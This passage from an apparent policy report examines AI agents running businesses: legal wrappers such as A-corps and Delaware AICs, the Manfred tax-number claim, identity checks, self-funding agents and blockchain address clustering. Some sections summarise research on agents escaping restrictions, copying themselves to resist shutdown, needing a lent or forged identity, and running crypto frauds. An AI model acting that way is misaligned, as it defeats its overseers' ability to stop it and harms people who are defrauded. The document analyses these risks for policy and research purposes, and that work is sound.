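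Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. At the example firm, one agent might be allowed to spend up to $1,000 a month on data, while another could sign contracts with customers.

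The certificate resembles a blockchain private key, but a contract signed with it would bind a company with known human owners, who would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Certificates would work well for contracts, because a customer could refuse to deal with any agent that had none, but less well for the home network, because an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to present one.

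Thick identification depends on a prediction about how AIs would behave. Arbel and colleagues reason that AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and that an A-corp would own those resources. They predict that the AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might spend the money differently. Over time, each A-corp would act like a single agent with stable goals, and a fine would deter it by taking away resources it needed.

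The argument is plausible for agents that plan far ahead and guard their budgets, but the AIXBT theft and Lobstar Wilde's mistaken $450,000 payment suggest some agents guard them badly. An A-corp whose manager could be tricked into sharing its certificate would not settle into one coherent set of goals. A thief could also use the certificate to make contracts that appeared to come from the company, so the law would need a rule for those contracts.

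The paper suggests that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and it discusses legal mandates. That seems right, because the people with the most to hide would be the last to register. An A-corp must have identifiable human owners, an important requirement that Delaware's draft lacks, since an AIC's member in the sandbox would be another Delaware entity.

### Manfred's tax number

Some people believe an AI agent has already formed its own company. On May 1, 2026, a small firm called ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an Employer Identification Number, which identifies a business for tax purposes. Manfred reportedly received the number within seconds, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a crypto wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company", according to BlockEden.xyz.

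The IRS's rules make that description hard to accept. Its instructions for the application, Form SS-4, require the applicant to name a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity. Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be an individual with their own taxpayer number. The IRS also tells applicants not to name a nominee, someone with only temporary authority to help set up the business.

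So the form either named a human, such as Conder, or contained false information. If it named a human, Manfred did the paperwork for a company that the IRS considers human-controlled. If the information was false, the number shows only that the IRS's online system accepted it. In either case, the number doesn't support the claim that the US government recognized a company without humans.

The bank account also raises the question of who is behind the LLC. BlockEden.xyz points out that banks must identify the people behind a business customer, and that Manfred has no passport or driver's license to show. A tax number does not create a company. Public descriptions of Manfred do not establish who owns the LLC or who filed its papers with a state.

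If ClawBank's account is accurate, the episode is still decent evidence that an AI agent can at least do most of the clerical work of starting a business. That would make it cheap for one person to form hundreds of companies and put an agent in each.

### What the public record would show

Someone who looked up an AIC in Delaware's register would learn that an AI agent ran it, because the name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC", and the certificate would have to state that an AI agent managed the business. The certificate would also have to name the member and the registered agent, and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail. An ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate has to include much less.

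| What an outsider wants to know | Ordinary Delaware LLC | Wyoming DAO company | Delaware AIC (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does software run it? | Not stated | It is a DAO, which may or may not use AI agents | An AI agent manages it |
| Who owns it? | Not stated | Members need not be named | The member, which in the sandbox is another Delaware entity |
| Which humans are behind it? | Not stated | Not necessarily stated | Not necessarily stated |
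| Where is its crypto? | Not stated | The smart contract identifier may lead to it | Not stated |
| Who accepts court papers? | Registered agent | Registered agent | Registered agent |

The draft would not let an AIC add anything else to its certificate, even voluntarily. The register would not show which AI model ran the business, who had built it or how much money the company had. A summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training would go into the operating agreement, which the AIC would not have to file.

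Officials would know considerably more, because the application would include names and contact details, and any criminal convictions or civil judgments against the applicant and its key staff. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft exempts these records from the state's freedom of information law, though officials could share them with other agencies and grand juries. The registered agent would also have the name and contact details of an individual who represents the member.

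A journalist investigating the example firm would therefore find the member's name, but looking up that company might lead only to a Delaware certificate that names no shareholders. A customer would learn slightly more, because the AIC would have to provide the member's contact details before doing business. A Wyoming filing would be more useful for tracing money, since the smart contract's address could be used to look up years of payments on a public blockchain.

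None of these records would help identify a company that had quietly put an AI agent in charge. The owner of an ordinary LLC could let an agent make every decision without telling the state, as long as a human remained available to sign the forms. Even if Delaware's bill passed, a company without "AIC" in its name could still be run by an AI agent.

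## Can an AI-run organization do without a registered company?

A developer who runs the example firm in their own name already does without a company. The developer is a person, and can therefore sign the lease, sue customers and owe the contractors their fees. It is harder to say whether AI agents could keep the business going with neither a company nor a human to act for them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call agents that support themselves in this way a near-term possibility. The case for doing without a company needs four premises:

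1. The organization can hold its assets by key.
2. It can make agreements that work without courts.
3. Everything it needs is for sale from somebody who accepts such a customer.
4. It can survive without limited liability, insurance or the right to sue.

An organization has to meet all four conditions at once. A program that sells weather data for a cent a call might meet them, but a hospital run by AI agents would not.

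### Control of the firm's assets

Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable an agent's crypto wallet on the blockchain itself. In EigenCloud's *From wallet to company*, the crypto developer Eigen Labs extends the point from money to the whole business. It argues that a digital company without its legal entity is a bundle of digital property: a domain name, code, customer accounts, passwords for online services and a brand. An agent that controlled the bundle would, in practice, be running the company.

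However, most of that bundle is not on a blockchain. A registrar can suspend the domain, a host can delete the code, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze the savings. Eigen Labs concedes that agents have no legal standing by default, so an agent that lost its domain could not go to court to get it back.

The best reply is that a business mostly needs day-to-day control and can replace much of what it loses. If the example firm lost its website for two weeks, it might miss $15,000 in sales to customers who pay in crypto, but it would still have its money and probably a copy of its code. The premise is sound for money but weaker for everything else.

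### Agreements without courts

An escrow can secure a single payment, but only up to the amount deposited. Xu suggests reputation as a further safeguard. Each job an agent completed would add to its score on the blockchain. The agent could pledge that score as collateral and would lose standing if it defaulted.

If a good record brings the example firm an extra $2,000 of profit a month and would take a year to rebuild, it is worth about $24,000. The firm would not give up that record to cheat a customer out of $10,000, but it might to avoid paying the retailer $80,000 for a ruinous mistake.

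A more basic problem, according to Allen and colleagues, is that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. Its operator may also be anonymous, so the bad reputation can't be tied to a particular person, and the operator can create a new key for free. Registries of agents don't solve this, because the entries are mostly claims that agents or their makers post about themselves. A trusted authority would have to check those claims, and the reason for using a blockchain was to avoid relying on one.

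Spending caps and automatic cut-offs, which suspend an agent that starts paying out unusually fast, can limit harm in advance, but they don't make anyone pay compensation for it. Agents can therefore do without courts when deals are small, frequent and easy to check. Buying market data fits that description better than selling a $10,000 analysis.

### What sellers ask of their customers

A blockchain is open to anyone with a key, but each seller decides whom to serve and on what terms.

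| Purchase | Can an agent pay in crypto? | Where somebody is likely to check identity |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and servers | Yes, with some suppliers | At large cloud providers, when a customer opens an account |
| A bank account | Not applicable | At the bank, before the account opens |
| Freelance work | Yes, with some workers | On some freelance platforms |
| Employees | Possibly, for the wages | At the tax office, which wants a named employer |
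| A server room | Possibly, month by month | At the landlord's, before a long lease |

#### Computing

Computing is the easiest of these to buy. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to language models for crypto, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and cloud providers that are beginning to rent out servers on similar terms. A supplier that takes stablecoins may still require customers to disclose information about themselves and to use an account that it can close. Qu and colleagues accept that an agent with plenty of money can be stopped if it depends on one host, or on an account that required identification.

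Decentralized networks, in which people rent out their own processors, reduce that dependence. According to Allen and colleagues, renting a processor on these networks can cost substantially less than at an ordinary cloud provider. They think small jobs, such as running a finished model, are likely to be cheaper overall, though nobody has compared the costs systematically. The example firm's data analysis is probably such a job. If the firm saved a fifth of its $30,000 computing bill, it would pay $24,000.

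#### Banking

Banks come closest to refusing outright. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that a software agent can be a counterparty in regulated finance only if it gets through account opening, identity checks and money-laundering checks, and somebody accepts liability for it. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* describes a service from Meow, a financial-technology company, that lets an agent complete the whole application and then operate the account, but the legal account holder is still a human or a company that has passed the checks.

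Financial firms are adapting to agents while keeping those checks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions. Gordon's *'Know your agent'* (2026) reports that the company is also working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to recognize trusted agents. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs a sister company, told the Fortune Leaders Forum in Macau that a bank needs to know who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorized it. If an agent has no owner, a bank cannot establish the last two.

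Banks are less strict about agents in practice than in policy. Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, reports that US banks have found such agents in customers' accounts. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) quotes two industry leaders who said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. These gaps help an agent use an account its human already has, but they don't let an agent with nobody behind it open one.

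#### Users and money transmitters

An agent can buy computing with stablecoins without meeting a bank's checks partly because of how the United States classifies people who handle crypto. FinCEN (2013) divided them into three groups:

- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services.
- An exchanger is in the business of trading virtual currency for ordinary money or for other virtual currency.
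- An administrator is in the business of issuing a virtual currency and has the authority to redeem it.

Exchangers and administrators are normally money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, file reports and keep certain records. Users have none of these duties. (They still have to obey other laws, including those on tax and sanctions.)

The example firm sells analyses for stablecoins, which it spends on computing, so whoever is legally responsible for it is most plausibly a user. If its agents began changing other people's bitcoin into dollars for a 1% fee, that person would become an exchanger. If the firm accepted $5,000 from the retailer only to forward it to one of the retailer's suppliers, that would probably count as money transmission too.

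Regulation therefore falls mainly on the on-ramps and off-ramps, where it is also most practical. An exchange has staff, a bank account and a list of customers, whereas no company runs Bitcoin and its users are numerous and hard to identify. Marino and Juels describe the ramps as one of the few places where authorities can exert control, but add that some exchanges enforce the rules poorly. Allen and colleagues observe that agents paying one another directly from their own wallets never go through the ramps.

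The number of identity checks the example firm faces thus depends on how often it needs dollars. If it pays a contractor $2,000 in stablecoins and the contractor sells them to pay the rent, the contractor, not the firm, shows an identity document. Customers who pay by bank transfer are a bigger difficulty. A service that collected their $20,000 a month and passed it on to the firm as stablecoins would be an exchanger and would have to identify the firm as its client. Hiring somebody else to receive the bank transfers would only move the identity check elsewhere.

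#### Human labor

Many freelancers care more about being paid promptly than about who pays them. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform through which agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world. Marino and Juels point out that a supplier may not even know that its customer is an AI agent. If the example firm has four contractors who each earn $2,000 a month and are paid weekly, each has at most about $500 at risk, and many people already take that risk with strangers.

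Employing people is harder because an employer has to report wages to the tax authorities. This takes a tax number, and the IRS requires the application for one to name a responsible human. Andon Labs is the formal employer of the two people who work at Luna's shop in San Francisco.

An agent could pay a person to open accounts and sign forms on its behalf. The accounts would then be in that person's name, so the organization would in effect still have a human principal. If the person emptied the accounts, the agent could not sue, and if the agent broke the law, the person would have to answer for it.

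#### Premises and hardware

An AI-run firm without a registered company can rent computing by the hour instead of leasing a server room. Few landlords would sign a three-year lease with a tenant that the law does not recognize. The computing supplier is usually a registered company with its own lease, electricity contract and insurance. In this sense, the firm does without a company of its own by buying from organizations that have one.

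Xu proposes that agents go further and deal directly with the owners of machines and power plants. People would list their processors on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time on them. Agents would also negotiate electricity prices with producers, while oracles report the meter readings. Even then, each machine would stand in a building that some person or company owned or rented. Agents could buy from thousands of these suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them, but they would still depend on suppliers with legal personality.

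An AI-run organization can therefore buy digital services and freelance work without a registered company. It can't get a bank account or a long lease without one, and it is doubtful that it can hire employees. These limits matter if the organization can't earn enough without those things.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without a human watching in real time, obtains and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change. They describe the path to such an agent as a series of levels.

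| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with software tools | Its human sponsor switches it off or withdraws its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn at least as much as it costs to run | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Persistent | Replace copies that stop running | Changes in markets or platforms that its methods can't handle |
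| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise and test its own methods and tools | No single party, if it works as described |

An agent reaches the second level when it meets a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a month. The terms on the right are the costs of running AI models, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

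The formula leaves out the $8,000 a month that the example firm pays its contractors and any compensation it pays for mistakes. If the firm made an $80,000 mistake every four years and paid for it, the average cost would be about $1,700 a month. An agent that breaks even on average over a year may still run out of money in March after a run of bad luck, so Qu and colleagues expect a self-funding agent to keep reserves.

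### Evidence on earnings and identity checks

There is stronger evidence that AI agents can do paid work than that they can earn enough to cover their own costs. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index, which tested agents on complete freelance projects such as architectural design and game development. Qu and colleagues quote a success rate of only 2.5% from it, but that figure is now out of date. According to Allen and colleagues, METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that the length of task agents can complete alone had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, a rate at which it more than triples in a year. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited agents at Anthropic that had written a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) with very little human guidance.

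There are no accounts showing whether AI agents earn more than they spend. Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures both revenue and cost, so an agent might finish a job and still lose money on it. They mention one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but they don't give its expenses. Eigen Labs says that Sovra, its cartoon-drawing agent, supports itself from its own revenue, but gives no figures. Most agents with wallets have relied on issuing joke tokens, and that income can vanish when buyers lose interest.

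Falling costs help. Qu and colleagues cite an AI system that can reportedly run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, the example firm's $30,000 would keep about 40 agents working around the clock.

Progress in AI may remove the problem of earning money, but it does not remove the obstacle of identity checks. Black and colleagues tested the steps an agent would need to copy itself onto outside servers, and Allen and colleagues report that models managed many of the steps but struggled with identity verification. Those tests also date from 2025, and agents now take Meow's customers through the entire process of opening a bank account, but they succeed because the applicant is a real customer. A more capable model would be better at filling in the forms but still would not have a genuine passport. An ownerless agent would need either a human to lend it an identity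 or a forged one.

### The example firm without its bank-paying customers

Without the customers who pay only by bank transfer to a company, the firm takes in $30,000 a month and spends $38,000. Its savings of $144,000 would cover the $8,000 monthly loss for 18 months.

But the firm would also have less work to do. If the work falls by 40%, in line with revenue, and a share *v* of the firm's costs varies with the amount of work, its monthly costs become $38,000 × (1 − 0.4*v*). The firm loses the full $8,000 if none of its costs vary. If all of them do, costs fall to $22,800 and it makes $7,200. It breaks even when *v* is about 0.53. More than half the costs of a business that rents computing by the hour and hires people by the job could well vary with the amount of work, so the firm would have a decent chance of surviving.

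Even if the firm can survive without a company, it would make more money with one. With a company and all its customers, it makes $12,000 a month. Without a company, it makes $4,800 a month less even in the best case. Forming a Delaware corporation through Stripe Atlas starts at $500, including a registered agent for the first year, according to Meow's *The One-Prompt Business*, so the company would pay for itself in less than a week. Cheaper computing would make it easier to break even without a company, but registered competitors would get the same savings and could cut their prices.

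An organization without a company therefore usually needs some motive besides profit, unless few of its customers require it to have one. Qu and colleagues suggest that a developer may release an agent as an experiment, out of ideology, or with malicious intent. They also argue that independence can be profitable in the long run, because an agent that relies on no single platform can't lose everything when one suspends its account. This is a better reason to use several platforms than to avoid registering, since a registered company can use several platforms too.

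### Going without limited liability, insurance or courts

Limited liability protects a company's owners, and an ownerless agent has none to protect. It can ask customers to pay in advance, so it seldom needs to sue anyone, and it can keep a reserve instead of buying insurance. Relying on a reserve is more plausible than it sounds if the agent truly has no owners.

Developers have little financial reason to build such an agent. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money when an agent makes copies of itself. Each copy can keep its own earnings, all of them can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first. But those versions also most need limited liability, because a developer who takes the profit is the person a court would most readily hold responsible.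 If the example firm's developer collected $2,000 a month, the retailer's $80,000 claim would equal 40 months of that income, and without a company the developer could lose their house to pay it.

Without an owner, the agent could not sue to recover its $144,000 if somebody tricked it into sending the money away. An insurer would want a policyholder with legal personality, so the reserve would have to cover thefts, every bad month, and disruptions caused by lawsuits against the agent's suppliers. The retailer's claim alone would take more than half of the reserve.

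The agent might not pay the retailer. With no company or principal behind the agent, the retailer may have nobody to sue, so the agent can leave it with the loss and survive a mistake that would bankrupt a small company. A careful retailer that saw a 5% chance of an $80,000 loss, with nobody to compensate it, should want about $4,000 off the price of a $10,000 analysis. A registered and insured competitor could charge the full price.

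A registered company is not always much better for the customer. If an uninsured LLC owed the retailer $80,000 and had only $5,000 in the bank, the retailer would be left $75,000 short. Registration gives the retailer a company to sue and a court that can look for assets, but the retailer will recover the full amount only if the company has enough assets or insurance.

### Harms to outsiders

The danger to third parties, who never agreed to a price, is more serious. Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto and smart contracts lets AI agents do harm in three new ways. "Autonomy" means others may be unable to stop or reverse what the agent does. "Anonymity" means they may not be able to tell which agent did it, or that an agent was involved at all. "Automaticity" means the agent can use a smart contract to promise payment to collaborators who would never have trusted the agent itself.

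In Marino and Juels's running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Investigators can't easily trace the scheme to the agent, and switching the agent off would not end it. Marino and Juels conclude that evaluators should treat access to crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent can use crypto to buy many other things, including the computing it would need to copy itself.

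Critics might answer that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by a new kind of perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that agents operate at scale, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals such as acquiring money. Scale is their strongest point, since human fraudsters also make mistakes and pursue money, but it suggests much more of an old harm as much as it suggests a new kind. A fraud with no fraudster to arrest would be more distinctive, but it requires an agent that keeps operating after its operator has left.

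Allen and colleagues call these "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They cite Pan and colleagues, who found that existing models could create a live copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues' models could not copy themselves to outside infrastructure from end to end.

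"Unstoppable" is probably too strong a word. Qu and colleagues claim only that it becomes difficult for any single party to shut such an agent down, and that a family of copies persists if new ones start faster than others stop. Each copy also has to cover its own costs. If the example firm loses $8,000 a month because too few customers pay in crypto, a second copy looking for the same customers would probably double the loss. Only agents that already earn a surplus, in a market with room for more copies, can persist this way. Some crimes might meet those conditions more easily than data analysis does, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize revenue could drift into illegal work because it pays better.

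Allen and colleagues propose remedies that act on the agent indirectly. Courts could freeze or seize its funds, and the people who materially enabled or profited from it would remain liable. Computing suppliers could watch for unusual patterns of automated purchases. Allen and colleagues think the law is unsettled, because financial regulation applies to an operator and it is unclear whom it would cover if no human directed the agent's transactions.

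### Mixed arrangements

Most AI-run organizations can use a company for some activities and do the rest without one. The table shows what the example firm would earn under four arrangements, before any rent for the server room and assuming its costs stay at $38,000.

| Arrangement | Monthly income | Profit or loss | Who owes the retailer $80,000? | What a company register shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
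| No company and no human principal | $30,000 | −$8,000 | Possibly nobody | Nothing |
| A human principal | $30,000 | −$8,000 | The human, personally | Nothing |
| A company only where somebody demands one | $50,000 | $12,000 | Open to dispute | The company, but not the wallet |
| A company for everything | $50,000 | $12,000 | The company | The company |

Having a human principal solves most of the legal problems, but it suits a cautious trial better than a growing firm. The business still can't collect the $20,000 from customers who insist on paying a company, and the developer is exposed to every claim against the business.

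An AI-run organization that uses a company for only some of its business makes as much money as one that uses a company for everything. The company would receive the bank transfers and sign the lease, while a wallet outside it would collect the other $30,000 and pay for computing. Someone who found the company in a register and obtained its bank statements would see only 40% of the organization's income.

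The legal position would be messier. If the retailer had paid the wallet for the faulty analysis, the company might deny any part in the deal. The retailer would answer that the same agents did all the work for the same owner, so the wallet effectively belonged to the company or the owner. A court might well agree, but the retailer would first have to discover the connection. An owner who wanted limited liability would do better to put the wallet's business in the company as well, because otherwise the protection would cover only 40% of the sales.

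Making full use of a registered company has also become much easier. *The One-Prompt Business* described how a human formed the company, waited a week or two for the tax number, and then let an agent open the bank account. By May 2026 an agent could form the company too, as Meow announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026). By default, agents cannot move money on their own. The customer decides whether the agent may make wire transfers and sets daily and per-transaction limits.

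Arvanaghi suggests a separate LLC for each agent or project, so that trouble in one does not spread to the others. Someone with ten projects could have ten companies, and a customer harmed by one could normally reach only that company's assets. Cheap registration may therefore produce more AI-run companies than crypto produces unregistered AI-run organizations. The best-known "zero-human company", Manfred's, is registered in Ohio, according to JBizNews, even though the agent's developer already offered it a crypto wallet. ClawBank now advertises that other agents can launch registered US companies too.

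Gong argues that agents create economic value in finance by widening the range of actions people can safely delegate, not by having as much freedom as possible. Meow's limits, for example, let an agent pay routine bills while a human keeps control of anything unusual. Many legitimate businesses would prefer that to an agent nobody can overrule.

### How the answer changes with scale

A very small operation has little use for a registered company. An agent that earns $200 a week would need two and a half weeks' revenue to pay a $500 formation fee. If it sells cheap digital goods for crypto and pays for its computing in crypto, its customers and suppliers may never ask for a registration number, and no customer would lose enough to consider suing.

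A registered company is worth having but not essential for a firm the size of the example. The firm can operate without customers who pay through banks if enough of its costs fall when it has less work.

A firm a hundred times larger, with $5 million a month in revenue, would find it much harder to manage without a registered company. It would want loans, insurance, long leases and employees, and its biggest customers would probably have purchasing departments that refuse to pay an anonymous wallet. Its savings would also be a more attractive target for thieves and for anyone seeking a freezing order. Escrow deposits would also tie up money the firm could otherwise use.

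These limits apply to each organization separately. If one developer owned a thousand agents that each earned $200 a week, the agents would together take in more than $10 million a year, and none of them would need a company. Each customer or supplier would see only a tiny business, and the most likely sign of a common owner would be payments between the agents' wallets.

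## How blockchain addresses are grouped and tied to names

If a developer registered a thousand small AI-run businesses in Britain, anyone could compare the directors and controllers in the register and see that the businesses belonged together. With only crypto wallets, there would be no names to compare, so an investigator would have to work from the payments. Addresses with a common controller often spend and receive money in ways that reveal the connection, and address clustering uses these patterns to group them.

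### Addresses, clusters, entities and names

An address is an identifier that anyone can read on the ledger. A cluster is a set of addresses an analyst has grouped by some rule. An entity is whoever controls the addresses, and an ideal cluster would contain all of one entity's addresses and no others. A name is a label that identifies the entity, such as the name of an exchange or a person. An analyst can mistakenly group two entities' addresses together or put the wrong name on a correct cluster.

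The controller of a blockchain address may not own the money in it. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole et al., 2013) defines the controller as the party one would expect to make the address's payments, so having the private key isn't enough. The paper describes a company that sold physical bitcoins and knew each coin's key. The buyer learned the key too, as did an exchange if the buyer redeemed the coin there. The exchange then became the controller, although the money still belonged to the buyer. Similarly, if the example firm kept its savings with a custodial wallet provider, clustering would lead to the provider.

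### The multi-input rule

When one Bitcoin payment spends coins from several addresses, the multi-input rule assigns those addresses to the same controller. An analyst can apply the rule to the whole ledger in four steps.

1. Put every address in a cluster of its own.
2. Go through the transactions one by one.
3. Whenever a transaction spends from two or more addresses, merge the clusters that contain them.
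4. Stop after the last transaction, and treat each remaining cluster as one entity.

Programs can do the merging quickly with a standard algorithm called union-find. Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025), in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*, used it to group about 40 million addresses on Cardano, a blockchain that tracks funds much as Bitcoin does.

In an earlier example, the firm paid a contractor 0.6 bitcoin from addresses A and B, and the change went to C. The rule merges A and B but not C. Later, a customer pays 0.2 bitcoin to B, and the firm pays a supplier 0.3. The firm's wallet spends the 0.2 at B and the 0.1999 at C, sends 0.0998 in change to a new address, D, and leaves 0.0001 as the fee. Because B and C fund this payment together and B is already grouped with A, the rule now puts all three in one cluster, even though A and C have never funded the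 same payment.

Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the rule to the entire Bitcoin ledger in April 2013. It reduced about 12 million addresses to 6.6 million users, which they considered a generous upper limit. They thought the rule was quite safe because strangers who spent together would have to show each other their private keys.

Strangers can make a joint payment without sharing keys, because each can sign for their own coins. Suppose a photographer the firm has never met has bitcoin at address X, which the rule has already merged with the photographer's other addresses, Y and Z. The firm receives more bitcoin at A. The two then use CoinJoin, which combines several people's payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom. The transaction spends from A and X, so the rule treats the firm and the photographer as one entity.

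| Event | Clusters afterward |
|---|---|
| The firm pays the contractor from A and B | A, B |
| The firm pays the supplier from B and C | A, B, C |
| An analyst recognizes D as the firm's change | A, B, C, D |
| The firm and the photographer pay jointly from A and X | A, B, C, D, X, Y, Z |

If an investigator had already connected B to the firm, the photographer's whole income would look like the firm's. No later payment would correct the mistake, because the algorithm can only merge clusters. Analysts therefore try to recognize joint payments, often by their equal-sized outputs, and leave them out of the clustering.

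### Change addresses

The multi-input rule cannot link D to the firm's other addresses until the firm spends from D and another address in the same transaction. But the rest of the firm's money went to D, so an investigator tracing it needs to identify D before then.

Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed a second rule based on how wallets behave. Many wallets create a new address each time they return change to the payer, whereas people often receive payments at addresses they have used before. The rule treats an output as change if its address has never appeared on the ledger and every other output's address has. It excludes newly mined coins and payments that return change to an address they spent from. If the supplier had been paid at its address before, D would be the only new address, and the rule would assign it to the firm. If the supplier had also used a new address, the rule would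 not label any output as change.

This rule is riskier. One wrong link can merge two huge clusters, so even after refinements brought the rule's measured error rate below 1%, it still produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that included both the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road. The researchers found that some people used a change address twice or chose their own, which made other people's new addresses look like change. They excluded such payments, removed a few other errors by hand, and ended up with 3.4 million clusters.

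### Why simple rules work, and how researchers refined them

Bitcoin users could prevent much of this grouping by using a new address for every payment and never spending from two at once. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, found that many did neither. Big services were especially visible. The 1,955 clusters with between 1,000 and 10 million addresses contained 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs. An analyst who can name the services behind these clusters knows at least one side of many payments. Those names are probably more useful for investigating the example firm than the size of its own cluster, because they can show which exchanges and suppliers it deals with.

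Harrigan and Fretter also noticed that large clusters usually grow by absorbing small ones, so a merger of two large clusters is a warning sign. Many of the largest jumps in size came from Mt. Gox, which let customers import their own private keys. Its cluster grew to more than 10 million addresses, many of which had belonged to customers.

For years, nobody could properly test the rules for finding change, because outsiders seldom know which output was the change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, realized that people often reveal this through later payments. In the example, C was only a suspected change address when the firm paid the contractor. Once the firm spent from B and C together, the multi-input rule showed that C belonged to the firm and so had received the change. Möser and Narayanan collected 35 million payments whose change output had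 been revealed in this way and tested 26 rules on them.

Several of the rules would pick out D in the payment to the supplier:

- *Unnecessary inputs.* If the supplier's price had been 0.0998 bitcoin, the firm could have paid it from B alone. It also used C, so the price was probably 0.3.
- *Round numbers.* People set prices such as 0.3 more often than prices such as 0.0998.
- *Matching habits.* Wallet programs differ in technical details, such as how they set fees. If the transaction that later spends from D has the same details as the firm's earlier payments, D is probably the firm's.

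Most of the rules made few mistakes but applied to only a small share of payments, and their usefulness changed as wallets changed. Möser and Narayanan therefore trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. At low rates of false alarms, it found twice as many change addresses as a majority vote among the rules. Applying all its predictions still merged clusters that should have stayed separate, so they added limits to keep entities that often dealt with each other from being treated as one.

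The test underrepresents people who carefully avoid spending their change together with an older address, because it includes only people who eventually did so. The careful group could include well-written AI agents as well as criminals.

*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) describes a method meant to undo bad merges in the clusters that older rules produce. The method trains a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between addresses, to give each address a position in an abstract space. Addresses in the same cluster should end up close together. Within each cluster, the method then builds a tree by joining the closest addresses first, and cuts it wherever two branches are too far apart.

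In the example, the firm's four addresses might form one branch and the photographer's three another, connected only by the joint payment. Cutting that connection would separate the two entities again. On a set of addresses with known owners, the method more than halved the share of false links, though it also separated more addresses that belonged together. It needed special training to handle joint payments well, because the network treats addresses that spend together as close even when their owners are unrelated.

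### Methods for Ethereum-type blockchains

An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from one address and leaves no change, so neither of the Bitcoin rules applies. Analysts instead look for points where the transactions of several addresses converge.

#### Shared deposit addresses

Exchanges are the most useful places where funds from different addresses meet. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and later moves the funds sent there into its main wallet. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) traces about 174.66 ether from a customer to a deposit address at Binance, a large exchange, and then to a main wallet. An analyst who knows the main wallet can therefore work backward to the deposit addresses.

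The next step is to see who pays into these deposit addresses. If the example firm's two Ethereum addresses, E and F, both send money to the same deposit address, an observer can infer that they probably belong to the same customer. *Tutela* (2022), an open-source privacy tool, automates this. It looks for deposit addresses by finding any address that receives a payment and forwards nearly the same amount to an exchange within a set time. If the limits are a difference of 0.01 ether and a delay of one day, an address that received 2 ether at noon and forwarded 1.998 at three o'clock would count as a deposit address. The tool then groups the addresses that paid into the same deposit address.

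The algorithm in *Tutela* would wrongly group two clients as the same entity if a contractor asked both to pay straight into the contractor's own deposit address. This mistake could be common for an organization that pays many freelancers. *Tutela* attributes any uncertainty in its groups to the difficulty of recognizing deposit addresses, which therefore seems too optimistic.

#### A common source of funds

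A new address needs ether to pay fees, and the transfer that supplies it can link the address to others. If a developer set up a thousand agents and sent each 0.01 ether from the same address, those first payments would connect them all.

*ZAPs* (2026) describes a system for stopping people from collecting rewards through many fake accounts. The system groups wallets by the address that first funded them, after excluding exchanges and bridges (services that move assets between blockchains) because they fund thousands of unrelated people. In one scan it excluded 39 such funders. A shared registered agent in Delaware is similarly weak evidence that companies are connected, since one agent may serve thousands of unconnected companies.

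The system then divides the standard deviation of each activity measure by its mean and averages the results to check whether the wallets in a group behave too uniformly. If five wallets make 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 trades, the ratio for trades is about 0.01. If they make 10, 40, 90, 110 and 250, it is about 0.83. The first group looks much more like one operation, especially if other measures are just as uniform.

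#### Timing and order

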